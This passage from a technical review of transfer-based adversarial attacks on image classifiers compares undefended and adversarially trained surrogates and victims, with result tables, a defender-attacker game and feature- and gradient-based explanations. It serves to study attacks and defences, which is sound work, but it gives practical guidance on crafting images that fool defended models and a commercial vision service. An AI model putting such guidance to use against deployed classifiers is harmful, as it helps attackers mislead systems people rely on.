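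| Attack from ResNet-50 | Error, Inception-v3 | Error, adversarially trained model | Excess if clean error is 38% | Excess if clean error is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 39.7% | 1.7 points | 9.7 points |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4% | 40.6% | 2.6 points | 10.6 points |
| DIM | 57.1% | 41.4% | 3.4 points | 11.4 points |
| VMI-FGSM | 57.3% | 41.9% | 3.9 points | 11.9 points |
| MEF | 91.4% | 47.6% | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |
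| L2T | 90.7% | 48.6% | 10.6 points | 18.6 points |
| PGN | 85.5% | 49.0% | 11.0 points | 19.0 points |
| DeCoWA | 94.2% | 50.5% | 12.5 points | 20.5 points |
| OPS | 98.7% | 60.9% | 22.9 points | 30.9 points |
| DRA | 95.0% | 70.8% | 32.8 points | 40.8 points |

Apart from OPS and DRA, every untargeted attack in the benchmark produced an error rate between 38% and 51% on this victim. Most of that error was already present on clean images. The differences between attacks, which don't depend on the clean error, are small. Replacing I-FGSM with MEF raised the error by 74 points on Inception-v3 and by 8 points on the adversarially trained model. The generator LTP fooled Inception-v3 on 98.8% of the photographs, but the adversarially trained model's error under LTP was 41.1%, hardly more than under I-FGSM.

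Changing the surrogate's architecture did not help either. Ten attacks designed for transformers, using images crafted on a ViT, scored between 42.9% and 50.4%. The basic ensemble of four CNNs scored 43.4%.

### Why DRA and OPS do better

DRA was less successful than OPS against all seven undefended victims, with the largest gap on PiT (77.7% against 95.3%), but it was ten points ahead against the adversarially trained model. This is probably because DRA fine-tunes its ResNet-50 surrogate before the attack, so the images no longer come from an ordinary undefended model. Wang and colleagues do not report how robust the fine-tuned network is, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning acts as a mild form of adversarial training.

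OPS keeps the ordinary ResNet-50, but a perturbation that survives its strong random transformations and noise cannot depend on fine detail. Results against two other defences in the benchmark are consistent with this. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, while DiffPure first uses an image-generating model to remove the perturbation. MEF reached 41.2% against randomised smoothing and 44.3% against DiffPure, and OPS reached 69.4% and 88.9%.

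Both results may depend on the perturbation budget. The older attacks became six to eleven times as successful on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 when the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. *RobustBlack* does not include OPS or DRA, so it is unclear whether either would add more than a few points of error at 4/255.

### Targeted attacks and one doubtful figure

Making an adversarially trained model give a chosen label is far harder. With 300 steps at 16/255, almost every targeted attack in the benchmark succeeded on 0.0% to 0.3% of the photographs. L2T succeeded on 0.2%, compared with 79.4% when the victim was Inception-v3.

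The benchmark lists one exception, a targeted success rate of 45.2% for OPS. This is probably an error, because it is higher than the rate for OPS on any undefended victim except the surrogate, including Inception-v3 (27.3%) and ViT (13.0%). It is also hard to reconcile with the untargeted result, where OPS added only about 23 to 31 percentage points of error, counting any wrong label. The table compares OPS with L2T and with DEM, an untargeted attack that resizes the image in several ways. The benchmark's other defences include HGD and NRP, networks that clean the image before classification.

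| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS, listed as targeted | 45.2% | 70.0% | 36.3% | 48.8% | 39.1% |
| DEM, untargeted | 45.5% | 74.8% | 36.0% | 59.3% | 35.6% |
| L2T, targeted | 0.2% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The OPS row looks like a set of untargeted results. The simplest explanation is that the program counted any wrong label as a success for the defended models. Wang and colleagues don't comment on the figure, which does not fit their statement that all the attacks in this group have limited effect on defences. Until someone repeats the test, the figure is not good evidence that targeted images from an undefended surrogate can fool an adversarially trained model.

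### Adversarially trained CNNs and transformers

Undefended transformers are harder to fool than undefended CNNs when the images come from a CNN. After adversarial training, most of that difference disappears.

Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether transformers were more robust. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the use of different perturbation budgets, so they measured accuracy over a range of budgets. They found that adversarial training worked much better on transformers than on CNNs. Swin did best, keeping more than 60% accuracy at 4/255. They credit its combination of self-attention with a hierarchy of layers, which they believe helps the training focus on features that span the whole image.

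Newer CNNs are nearly as robust as vision transformers. Liu and colleagues trained the CNN ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin in versions of almost equal size, and RobustBench lists both. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the base ConvNeXt keeps 55.82% accuracy and the base Swin 56.16%, while the large versions keep 58.48% and 59.56%. These pairs also allow the fairest comparison of the two architectures on transferred images, because the models share a training recipe. The table shows changed predictions at 16/255 in the tests by Djilani and colleagues, who used an undefended WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate.

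| Attack | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MI) | 4.2% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Variance tuning (VMI) | 5.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| LGV | 6.1% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gradient smoothing (TI) | 7.5% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| UAP | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Swin was slightly harder to fool than its counterpart in both pairs under nine of the ten transfer attacks, with UAP as the exception. The gap never exceeded about 1.4 points. Since the surrogate was a CNN, Swin's small advantage may come from having an architecture less similar to the surrogate's, not from greater robustness. Among undefended models, OPS images crafted on a ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled ConvNeXt-B 2.7 times as often as they fooled ViT-B.

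The training recipe matters much more than the architecture here. At 16/255, the momentum attack changed 11.2% of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's predictions but only 4.2% of ConvNeXt-B's, although both are CNNs. The small ViT has slightly fewer parameters than ResNet-50 and did better, at 6.3%, but it also had a newer recipe and convolutional first layers. It is still unknown how a plain ViT and a ResNet-50 would compare after identical adversarial training.

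### The cost in clean accuracy

One-step training cost almost nothing on clean photographs, and ensemble training raised clean error by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Multi-step training of a ResNet-50 costs much more. *RobustBlack* does not list clean accuracy, but its figures imply it. The ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues keeps 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, which has a success rate of 43.84%. If that rate is the share of correct answers that AutoAttack broke, the clean accuracy is

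$$\frac{34.96\%}{1 - 0.4384} \approx 62\%.$$

If the figure were instead a share of all photographs, clean accuracy could be as high as 79%, which is implausible because the original undefended ResNet-50 reaches only 77%. Adversarial training therefore lowered this network's clean accuracy by roughly 15 points. The true drop may be a little smaller, because the 77% comes from averaging predictions over ten crops of each photograph.

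Whether adversarial training benefits a defender depends on how many attacks to expect. At 4/255, LGV reduces the undefended ResNet-50 to at most 10% accuracy and the adversarially trained one to about 60%. On clean photographs, the undefended model is 77% accurate and the defended one 62%, so the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 23% of incoming images are adversarial. A defender who expects fewer attacks may still prefer the defended model if mistakes caused by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones.

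With larger models and better training recipes, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less. The same calculation gives a clean accuracy of about 74% for the small ViT and 80% for Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues argue that large models with extensive data augmentation no longer lose any clean accuracy through adversarial training. Their tests do not settle this, because they include no undefended Swin-L with the same pre-training for comparison. Liu and colleagues found that, for a given architecture, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on most of their datasets of naturally altered images, which include unusual viewpoints, drawings and photographs degraded by noise or weather.

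## Images crafted on adversarially trained models

An attacker can also craft the image on an adversarially trained model, since many are free to download. Such images work better against adversarially trained victims than images from undefended surrogates do. Against undefended victims, the results range from a large gain to a large loss. Light adversarial training of the surrogate helps, while heavy training combined with a small perturbation budget makes the attack much weaker.

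### Light training and targeted attacks

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, crafted targeted images on versions of ResNet-50 with different training budgets. Salman and colleagues had already trained these models. Their budgets limit the L2 norm of a perturbation, which is its overall length:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2},$$

with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, would change each value by about 0.07 of a level on the 0–255 scale. The attack itself could change every value by 16 levels, which allows a length of up to 24.3.

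The researchers took 1,000 photographs, one from each of 1,000 classes, and gave each a random target, so that every class served as a target once. They ran 300 steps with momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. The table shows how often the victim gave the target label. CLIP, a transformer-based model that learned to match images with captions, classifies a photograph by comparing it with the label names.

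| Surrogate's L2 training budget | Loss | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | Logit | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | Logit | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | Logit | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| 0 (undefended) | Cross-entropy | 10.6% | 40.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 50.8% | 78.8% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 58.2% | 69.9% | 29.9% | 19.9% |

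With the logit loss, adversarially training the surrogate at a budget of 0.1 raised success on Inception-v3 by about 30 points and on ViT more than eightfold. Success on all the CNN victims peaked at about this budget. At a budget of 1, success on DenseNet-121 was lower than with the undefended surrogate, but success on ViT and CLIP was higher than at 0.1. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture therefore has to compromise on the budget. Averaged over the ten victims with reported rates, the logit attack succeeded on 35.0% of the images from the undefended surrogate, 62.5% at a budget of 0.1 and 52.2% at a budget of 1.

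The best training budget also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, success on Inception-v3 was higher at a budget of 1 than at 0.1, probably because cross-entropy stalls once the surrogate assigns the target class a high probability, and this is harder to achieve with an adversarially trained surrogate.

The undefended baseline of 43.6% on Inception-v3 is far above the 9% to 19% that three other studies measured for the logit loss. Springer and colleagues used stronger random transformations (scaling from 3/4 to 4/3, cropping and mirroring) and took their victim models from a different software library. Either difference could explain the higher baseline. The comparison between training budgets is sound because the rest of the attack stayed the same, but the absolute rates may not carry over to other setups.

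### Why success peaks

Springer and colleagues suggest that the peak comes from two opposing effects. Light adversarial training makes the surrogate rely less on fragile patterns that other models may not share, so the attack has to alter patterns that many models use. Heavy training makes the surrogate ignore many patterns that undefended victims still rely on, so the attack does not alter those patterns.

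Adversarially trained victims also ignore the fragile patterns, so altering those patterns does not help fool them. Increasing the surrogate's training budget should therefore keep improving transfer to such victims, and the experiments support this. Targeted images from the undefended ResNet-50 did not transfer to five CNNs adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, even though the attack budget was much larger than the perturbations the victims had trained on. Success rose substantially as the surrogate's training budget increased.

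An appendix to *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* extends the tests to untargeted attacks, surrogate budgets of 3 and 5, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Success against undefended victims kept falling as the budget rose above 1. Light adversarial training also helped on CIFAR-10, but less than on ImageNet. All the ImageNet surrogates were ResNet-50s, so these experiments don't show whether light adversarial training would also make a ViT a better surrogate.

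### Combining a trained surrogate with a better attack

Since light adversarial training changes only the surrogate's weights, an attacker can combine it with almost any attack. Zeng and colleagues combined it with Everywhere, which puts the target class in many parts of the image. They report adversarially training their ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 0.01, the smallest that Springer and colleagues tested. The table gives targeted success rates at 16/255.

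| Attack | Inception-v3, undefended surrogate | Inception-v3, trained surrogate | Swin, undefended surrogate | Swin, trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9.1% | 26.1% | 13.4% | 23.2% |
| Logit with Everywhere | 22.3% | 30.8% | 28.8% | 41.6% |
| CFM | 41.4% | 51.8% | 41.5% | 47.5% |
| CFM with Everywhere | 55.3% | 58.3% | 54.2% | 60.2% |

The adversarially trained surrogate almost tripled the logit attack's success rate on Inception-v3 but added only three points for the strongest combination. On VGG-16, it lowered the logit attack's success rate from 61.9% to 55.9%. Averaged over four victim models, it added 7.4 points for the plain logit attack and 1.4 points for CFM with Everywhere. Better attacks and light adversarial training therefore seem to reduce some of the same overfitting to the surrogate.

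Zeng and colleagues also sent Google Cloud Vision 100 images crafted on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The service listed the target, or a label close to it in meaning, for 6 images with the logit attack, 26 with CFM and 47 with CFM and Everywhere. The logit attack had succeeded on 18 of 100 images in an earlier test by Zhao and colleagues, who crafted them on four undefended CNNs together. The service may have changed between the two tests, but the lower result with the logit attack suggests that one surrogate with light adversarial training does not replace an ensemble.

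### Untargeted attacks at a large budget

Awad and colleagues asked whether adversarial training makes models better surrogates for untargeted attacks. They applied free adversarial training to 36 architectures, with a budget of 2/255, and downloaded pretrained weights for the undefended versions. The transfer test used four small surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger victims (seven CNNs and ViT-B/16). It included an undefended and an adversarially trained version of each model. They ran MIG, the momentum attack with integrated gradients, at 16/255 on 2,000 photographs.

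The last two columns of the table show the victims' remaining accuracy corrected for their clean accuracy, which averaged 78.3% for the undefended victims and 64.3% for the adversarially trained ones.

| Surrogate | Victim | Remaining accuracy | Drop from clean accuracy | Drop as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 32.88% | 45.4 points | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Undefended | 26.58% | 51.7 points | 66% |
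| Undefended | Adversarially trained | 48.09% | 16.2 points | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 51.2 points | 80% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.16%, which they take as a sign that adversarially trained models share a weakness. But adversarially trained victims start with lower accuracy. Images from adversarially trained surrogates reduced the accuracy of trained and undefended victims by almost the same amount, about 51 or 52 percentage points. Relative to their accuracy before the attack, the trained victims still lost more, 80% against 66%. On either measure, adversarial training gave no protection against images from another adversarially trained model, although it protected well against images from undefended models.

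Switching to an adversarially trained surrogate added only 6.3 points on average against undefended victims, but the gain depended on architecture. The next table shows the drop from clean accuracy, calculated from the results for each pair of models.

| Direction | Undefended to undefended | Trained to undefended | Undefended to trained | Trained to trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN (21 pairs) | 50.2 points | 55.2 points | 17.1 points | 54.7 points |
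| CNN to ViT (3 pairs) | 31.4 points | 49.1 points | 13.3 points | 48.9 points |
| ViT to CNN (7 pairs) | 36.4 points | 43.2 points | 14.4 points | 40.0 points |
| ViT to ViT (1 pair) | 49.9 points | 44.4 points | 19.9 points | 61.3 points |

The largest gain against undefended victims, nearly 18 points, was from CNNs to the ViT. Springer and colleagues saw the same pattern in targeted attacks, where an adversarially trained CNN helped most against transformers. Among undefended models, images transferred better from the ViT to CNNs than from CNNs to the ViT, but the reverse was true once the surrogates were adversarially trained. This reversal was found with only one small ViT surrogate and one ViT victim, so it needs a larger test.

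Closely related models are an exception, where images crafted on an undefended surrogate transfer better. Images crafted on undefended DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of undefended DenseNet-201 to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for images crafted on adversarially trained DenseNet-121. Undefended surrogates also did better from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-B. An attacker who knows that the victim is undefended and which family it belongs to should therefore choose an undefended model from that family.

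The defence in this study was weak compared with the attack, whose budget was eight times the training budget. When Awad and colleagues attacked the eight trained victims directly with 20 steps of PGD at only 4/255, the models kept just 11% to 19% accuracy. The ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues keeps 35% at that budget under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The 51-point drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of small perturbations on well-defended models.

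### Untargeted attacks at a small budget

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested small perturbations on a much larger collection of models, 181 in total for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet victims were 68 undefended models from a public software library and 17 defended models from RobustBench. The attack budget was 4/255, and the test used 5,000 photographs.

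Crafting images on every defended model would have taken too much computation, so the researchers ranked them by accuracy under AutoAttack and used the worst, the median and the best as surrogates. The undefended surrogates were those that the attacks' inventors had used, or a default set. The table gives excess error averaged over nine attacks. Clean error was 24.22% for the undefended victims and 28.34% for the defended ones.

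| Surrogate | Excess error, undefended victims | Excess error, defended victims |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.21 points | 1.70 points |
| Worst defended | 5.36 points | 3.41 points |
| Median defended | 8.16 points | 4.22 points |
| Best defended | 7.75 points | 4.38 points |

An attacker does best when the surrogate and victim are either both defended or both undefended. Using a defended surrogate against an undefended victim lowers the success rate by about 25 points or more, while using an undefended surrogate against a defended victim lowers it by about two to three. Djilani and colleagues also found that robust surrogates gave a modest benefit at small budgets, raising success by 6.49 points on average.

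Results varied widely across the nine attacks. BIA and SSAH, the weakest attacks in the study, did slightly better against defended victims when they used undefended surrogates rather than defended ones. VNI-FGSM, which combines variance tuning with a form of momentum that looks one step ahead, raised the error of defended victims by 1.67 percentage points with undefended surrogates and by 8.07 with the median defended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks badly underestimated transfer attacks on defended models because they used only undefended surrogates. The increase is large relative to the earlier figures, but the highest error any attack caused on defended victims was 36.49%, about eight points above clean error.

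The robustness of a defended surrogate seemed to have little effect on transfer. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended models by robustness, took one from each tenth of the ranking and crafted images on it with all nine attacks. The correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance. The result is also compatible with the peak that Springer and colleagues found, since all ten models came from a leaderboard of defended models and were probably much more robust than the models at the peak.

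### The LGV exception

LGV trains the surrogate further before crafting the image. With the median defended surrogate, it raised the error of undefended victims by 30.76 points, while no other attack raised it by more than 10.62.

Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training gradually reduces the surrogate's robustness because it is ordinary training. They did not measure the surrogate's robustness afterwards, but the transfer results fit their explanation. With the median defended surrogate, LGV added 2.54 points to the error of defended victims, far less than the 8.07 added by VNI-FGSM and close to the 1.94 that LGV added with undefended surrogates. After the extra training, the defended surrogate behaved much like an undefended one against both kinds of victim.

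The fine-tuned surrogate still did worse than an undefended one, from which LGV added 38.91 points. LGV might have done better if it had stopped at the light robustness that works best for Springer and colleagues. Leaving LGV out of the averages strengthens the study's main result, because the other eight attacks added only 3.3 to 5.3 points to the error of undefended victims when they used defended surrogates.

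### A game between attacker and defender

Because the best surrogate depends on the victim, a defender might gain by keeping its choice secret. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks an undefended or a defended surrogate, the defender picks an undefended or a defended model, and the attacker's payoff is the victim's error. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, with the median defended surrogate, the payoffs are:

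| Attacker's surrogate | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If both sides choose in secret, neither has a single best choice. The attacker wants to match the defender, and the defender wants to avoid a match. In equilibrium, the defender uses an undefended model with a probability $q$ that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

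$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q), \qquad q \approx 0.215.$$

By the same reasoning, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate about 5.3% of the time, and the expected error is then 36.07%. If the defender must announce its choice, the attacker picks the matching surrogate, and the error is 58.16% for the undefended model or 36.41% for the defended one. The defender therefore picks the defended model, and having to announce the choice raises the error by 0.34 percentage points.

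Openness put the defender at a disadvantage for six of the nine attacks on ImageNet, by between 0.02 and 0.64 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the disadvantage was 0.18 points. On CIFAR-10, both sides chose defended models when the attack was VNI-FGSM, and secrecy did not help the defender.

The ImageNet result depends on clean error, which is 4.12 points lower for the undefended models. Images from the defended surrogate add more error to undefended victims than to defended ones, 10.62 points against 8.07, but the undefended victims still have the lower total error because their clean error is lower. If both kinds of model had the same clean error, the defended model would be the better choice against either surrogate, and the defender would have no reason to randomise. The 4.12-point gap comes from comparing 68 undefended models with 17 defended ones that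 differ in architecture and size, so the game could be quite different for a particular defender. The payoffs also assume that every incoming image is adversarial, which favours the defended model.

### Why the two large studies disagree

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates were about 6 points better than undefended ones against undefended victims, whereas Fenaux and colleagues found them about 25 points worse. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

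| | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | 16/255 | 4/255 |
| Surrogates' training budget | 2/255 | probably about 4/255 |
| Attacks | MIG | nine, including OPS and PGN |
| Architectures of the two kinds of surrogate | the same | different |
| Excess error, undefended to undefended | 45.4 points | 33.2 points |
| Excess error, trained to undefended | 51.7 points | 5.4 to 8.2 points |

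The most important factor is probably the size of the attack budget relative to the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues found that AutoAttack at 4/255 succeeded on only 26% to 51% of the photographs when it attacked nine RobustBench models directly. An attack at that budget often fails to fool even its own surrogate, so there are fewer successful adversarial images to transfer. Awad's four surrogates were much less resistant, with only 4% to 8% accuracy under PGD at 5/255, and the transfer test allowed more than three times that budget.

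The surrogate's training budget also affects transfer, even when the attack budget is fixed. Springer and colleagues always attacked at up to 16/255, and transfer to undefended victims still rose to a peak and then declined as the surrogate's training budget grew. Their L2 training budgets convert only roughly to L∞ budgets, but a perturbation of 2/255 can have an L2 norm of up to 3.0, and one of 4/255 up to 6.1. By this rough conversion, Awad's surrogates resemble the models trained with a budget of 3, and the training budget of Fenaux's surrogates exceeds the largest that Springer and colleagues tested.

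Springer and colleagues also measured how closely a victim's internal features follow those of the surrogate. When the surrogate was adversarially trained with a budget of 3, the similarity for Inception-v3 was back to about what it was with an undefended surrogate (0.57 against 0.58), but the similarity for ViT was still almost twice its undefended value (0.12 against 0.07). This matches Awad's results, where adversarially trained CNN surrogates helped little against undefended CNNs and a lot against the undefended ViT.

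The choice of undefended surrogate and attack also affects the comparison. At a quarter of the budget, the Admix attack added 46.87 points of error to Fenaux's undefended victims, slightly more than MIG added to Awad's, so Awad's undefended baseline was weak. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS fooled Inception-v3 almost twice as often as MIG did. A stronger attack might have removed the advantage of Awad's adversarially trained surrogates. Fenaux's test may instead favor undefended surrogates, because most of them were models that the attacks' inventors had chosen, while the defended ones were picked only for their robustness rank.

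The two studies agree much better about defended victims. Switching from undefended to adversarially trained surrogates multiplied excess error by 3.2 in Awad's test and by 2.0 to 2.6 in Fenaux's. The amounts differ, at 51 points against about 4, but Awad's victims had weaker adversarial training and faced perturbations four times as large.

No experiment has yet separated these causes. Doing so would require one set of architectures, each in an undefended version and in versions adversarially trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, all attacked with the same methods at both 4/255 and 16/255. Until then, it is unclear at what attack budget images crafted on an adversarially trained surrogate start to transfer better to undefended victims than images crafted on an undefended one, or whether they would still do so with the strongest attacks.

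### Ensembles of both kinds

An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim model is defended can craft each image on undefended and adversarially trained surrogates together. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined three undefended models (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B) with two adversarially trained ones (a ResNet-50 and the small transformer XCiT-S) and tested the resulting images on 31 other models.

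Like MEF, their attack, DRAP, raises the loss at the nearby image where the attack works worst. It finds that image separately for each surrogate $s_k$, which gets its own small change $e_k$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \; \min_{\|e_k\|_\infty \le \rho} L\big(s_k(x' + e_k),\, y\big).$$

A single change shared by all surrogates would be a compromise between models with different weaknesses, so it would test the image less severely. DRAP also fine-tunes each of the five models for 40 rounds and keeps a copy after each round, which gives $K = 200$ surrogates. Each step uses one copy, and the steps cycle through the five models.

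The table compares DRAP with attacks that used the five original models. SIA applies different random transformations to different parts of the photograph, and AdaEA adjusts the weight of each model during the attack. The untargeted rates include clean error.

| Attack | Undefended CNNs | Undefended transformers | Trained CNNs | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, untargeted, 4/255 | 40.4% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 11.9% |
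| SIA, untargeted, 4/255 | 82.9% | 49.2% | 17.5% | 12.8% |
| AdaEA, untargeted, 4/255 | 53.8% | 20.9% | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| DRAP, untargeted, 4/255 | 80.3% | 42.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% |
| I-FGSM, targeted, 16/255 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SIA, targeted, 16/255 | 62.0% | 41.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AdaEA, targeted, 16/255 | 34.6% | 18.9% | 13.3% | 11.4% |
| DRAP, targeted, 16/255 | 77.6% | 56.4% | 13.4% | 11.4% |

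In targeted attacks, adding adversarially trained models to an ensemble is not enough. SIA used the same two trained surrogates as AdaEA, but almost none of its images reached the target on trained victims. The difference probably comes from how the attacks combine the models. SIA averages the logits of all five. Adversarial training makes a model's output change less when the image changes, so a trained model has smaller gradients and an undefended one can outweigh it. If a pixel value has a gradient of +0.9 on an undefended model and −0.1 on a trained one, the average is +0.4, and the attack moves the value in the wrong direction for the trained model. DRAP computes one model's gradient at a time and divides it by its total size before adding it to the momentum, so each model has equal weight.

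About 87% of DRAP's targeted images failed on adversarially trained victims. In the untargeted test, DRAP's images raised the victims' error more than I-FGSM's did, by 10.3 points for CNNs and 8.3 for transformers. This gain is of the same order as the best results of Fenaux and colleagues at 4/255. Some victims, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50, shared an architecture with a surrogate, which made the attack easier.

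Zheng and colleagues tested how much each kind of surrogate mattered by removing one kind at a time and measuring attack success on victims of the same kind. Removing the undefended CNNs lowered success from 80.3% to 47.8%. The drop was smaller for the other kinds: 7.4 points for the undefended ViT, 1.2 points for the adversarially trained CNN, and 3.6 points for the adversarially trained transformer. Removing only half the copies of one kind had little effect.

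Undefended surrogates contributed little to success on adversarially trained victims, and vice versa. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise attackers with few models to mix undefended and adversarially trained surrogates before they mix CNNs and transformers. The small losses on trained victims are consistent with this advice, since one trained surrogate always remained to compensate for the removal of the other. Removing both at once would test the advice more directly.

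A mixed ensemble also makes it less useful to hide whether the victim is defended in the game of Fenaux and colleagues, where the attacker must choose one kind of surrogate. DRAP scores 2.6 points lower than SIA on undefended CNNs and 6.6 points lower on undefended transformers, but 7.4 points higher on adversarially trained victims of either architecture. An attacker who can use 200 surrogates therefore loses fairly little by not knowing whether the victim is defended.

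## Why adversarial training changes what transfers

Light adversarial training makes a surrogate better at fooling undefended victims, while heavier training reduces or reverses the gain. Adversarially trained victims resist images from undefended surrogates but are much more vulnerable to images from other adversarially trained models. Researchers have looked for the causes of these results in the patterns that models learn, the gradients of their losses, their internal features and the parts of a photograph they rely on.

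### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations carry real information. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps predict the label, however faint. They call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature. With two labels, $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

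$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each feature has mean $\pm\mu$, depending on the label, and variance $\sigma^2$. Ordinary training gives the feature a weight of $\mu/\sigma^2$. Adversarial training replaces $\sigma^2$ with

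$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^4},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the training budget.

Suppose a coarse feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a fine one has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They predict the label equally well because each has a mean equal to its standard deviation. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10, so a typical image scores 2, and lowering the fine feature by 0.2 reduces the score to 0. Adversarial training with $1/\lambda = 0.1$ changes the weights to 0.84 and 0.73. A typical image then scores 0.91, and the same change lowers the score by only 0.15. The classifier now relies far less on the fine feature, although that feature is as informative as before.

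To show that real classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a wrong label for each photograph and perturbed it slightly until an undefended ResNet-50 gave that label. They limited the L2 norm of the perturbation to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and to 3 on a set of ImageNet animals sorted into nine groups. They then trained a new classifier on the perturbed photographs with the wrong labels and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct ones.

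| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The classifier's 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 must come largely from the perturbations. Guessing would give 10%, and a classifier that learned from the visible objects would get the test photographs wrong, because every cat in the training set has the shifted label "deer". When the researchers crafted the perturbations on an adversarially trained model instead, accuracy fell to 5.8%, and the classifier gave the shifted label on 65.5% of the test photographs. Small perturbations seldom change an adversarially trained model's answer, so they added little evidence for the new labels, and the classifier learned to associate the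 visible objects with the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that robust features account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label result. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer and from which a classifier cannot learn. Adversarial images can therefore have sources other than non-robust features, but Nakkiran's result supports the link between these features and transfer.

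Ilyas and colleagues tested that link more directly by training five architectures on the shifted-label set. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often images crafted on the original ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary model of that architecture, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. But five architectures is a small sample, and those that learn well from this set may also differ in other ways that affect transfer.

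The theory correctly predicts that images from undefended surrogates will mostly fail on adversarially trained victims. It does not explain as easily why light adversarial training of the surrogate helps. If undefended models share their non-robust features, an undefended surrogate should already work well against them, and removing some of those features should not help. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible explanation, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. An attack on a lightly trained surrogate would then alter more of the patterns that undefended victims also use and fewer that are specific to the surrogate.

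### The size and direction of the victim's gradient

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer without reference to features. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the victim's loss is approximately

$$L_v(x+\delta) \approx L_v(x) + \delta^\top \nabla L_v(x).$$

If the attack limits the perturbation's L2 length to $\varepsilon$, the best choice on the surrogate is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient. The victim's loss then rises by

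$$\Delta L_v \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla L_s^\top \nabla L_v}{\|\nabla L_s\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|\nabla L_v\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. Only its direction matters, along with the size and direction of the victim's gradient.

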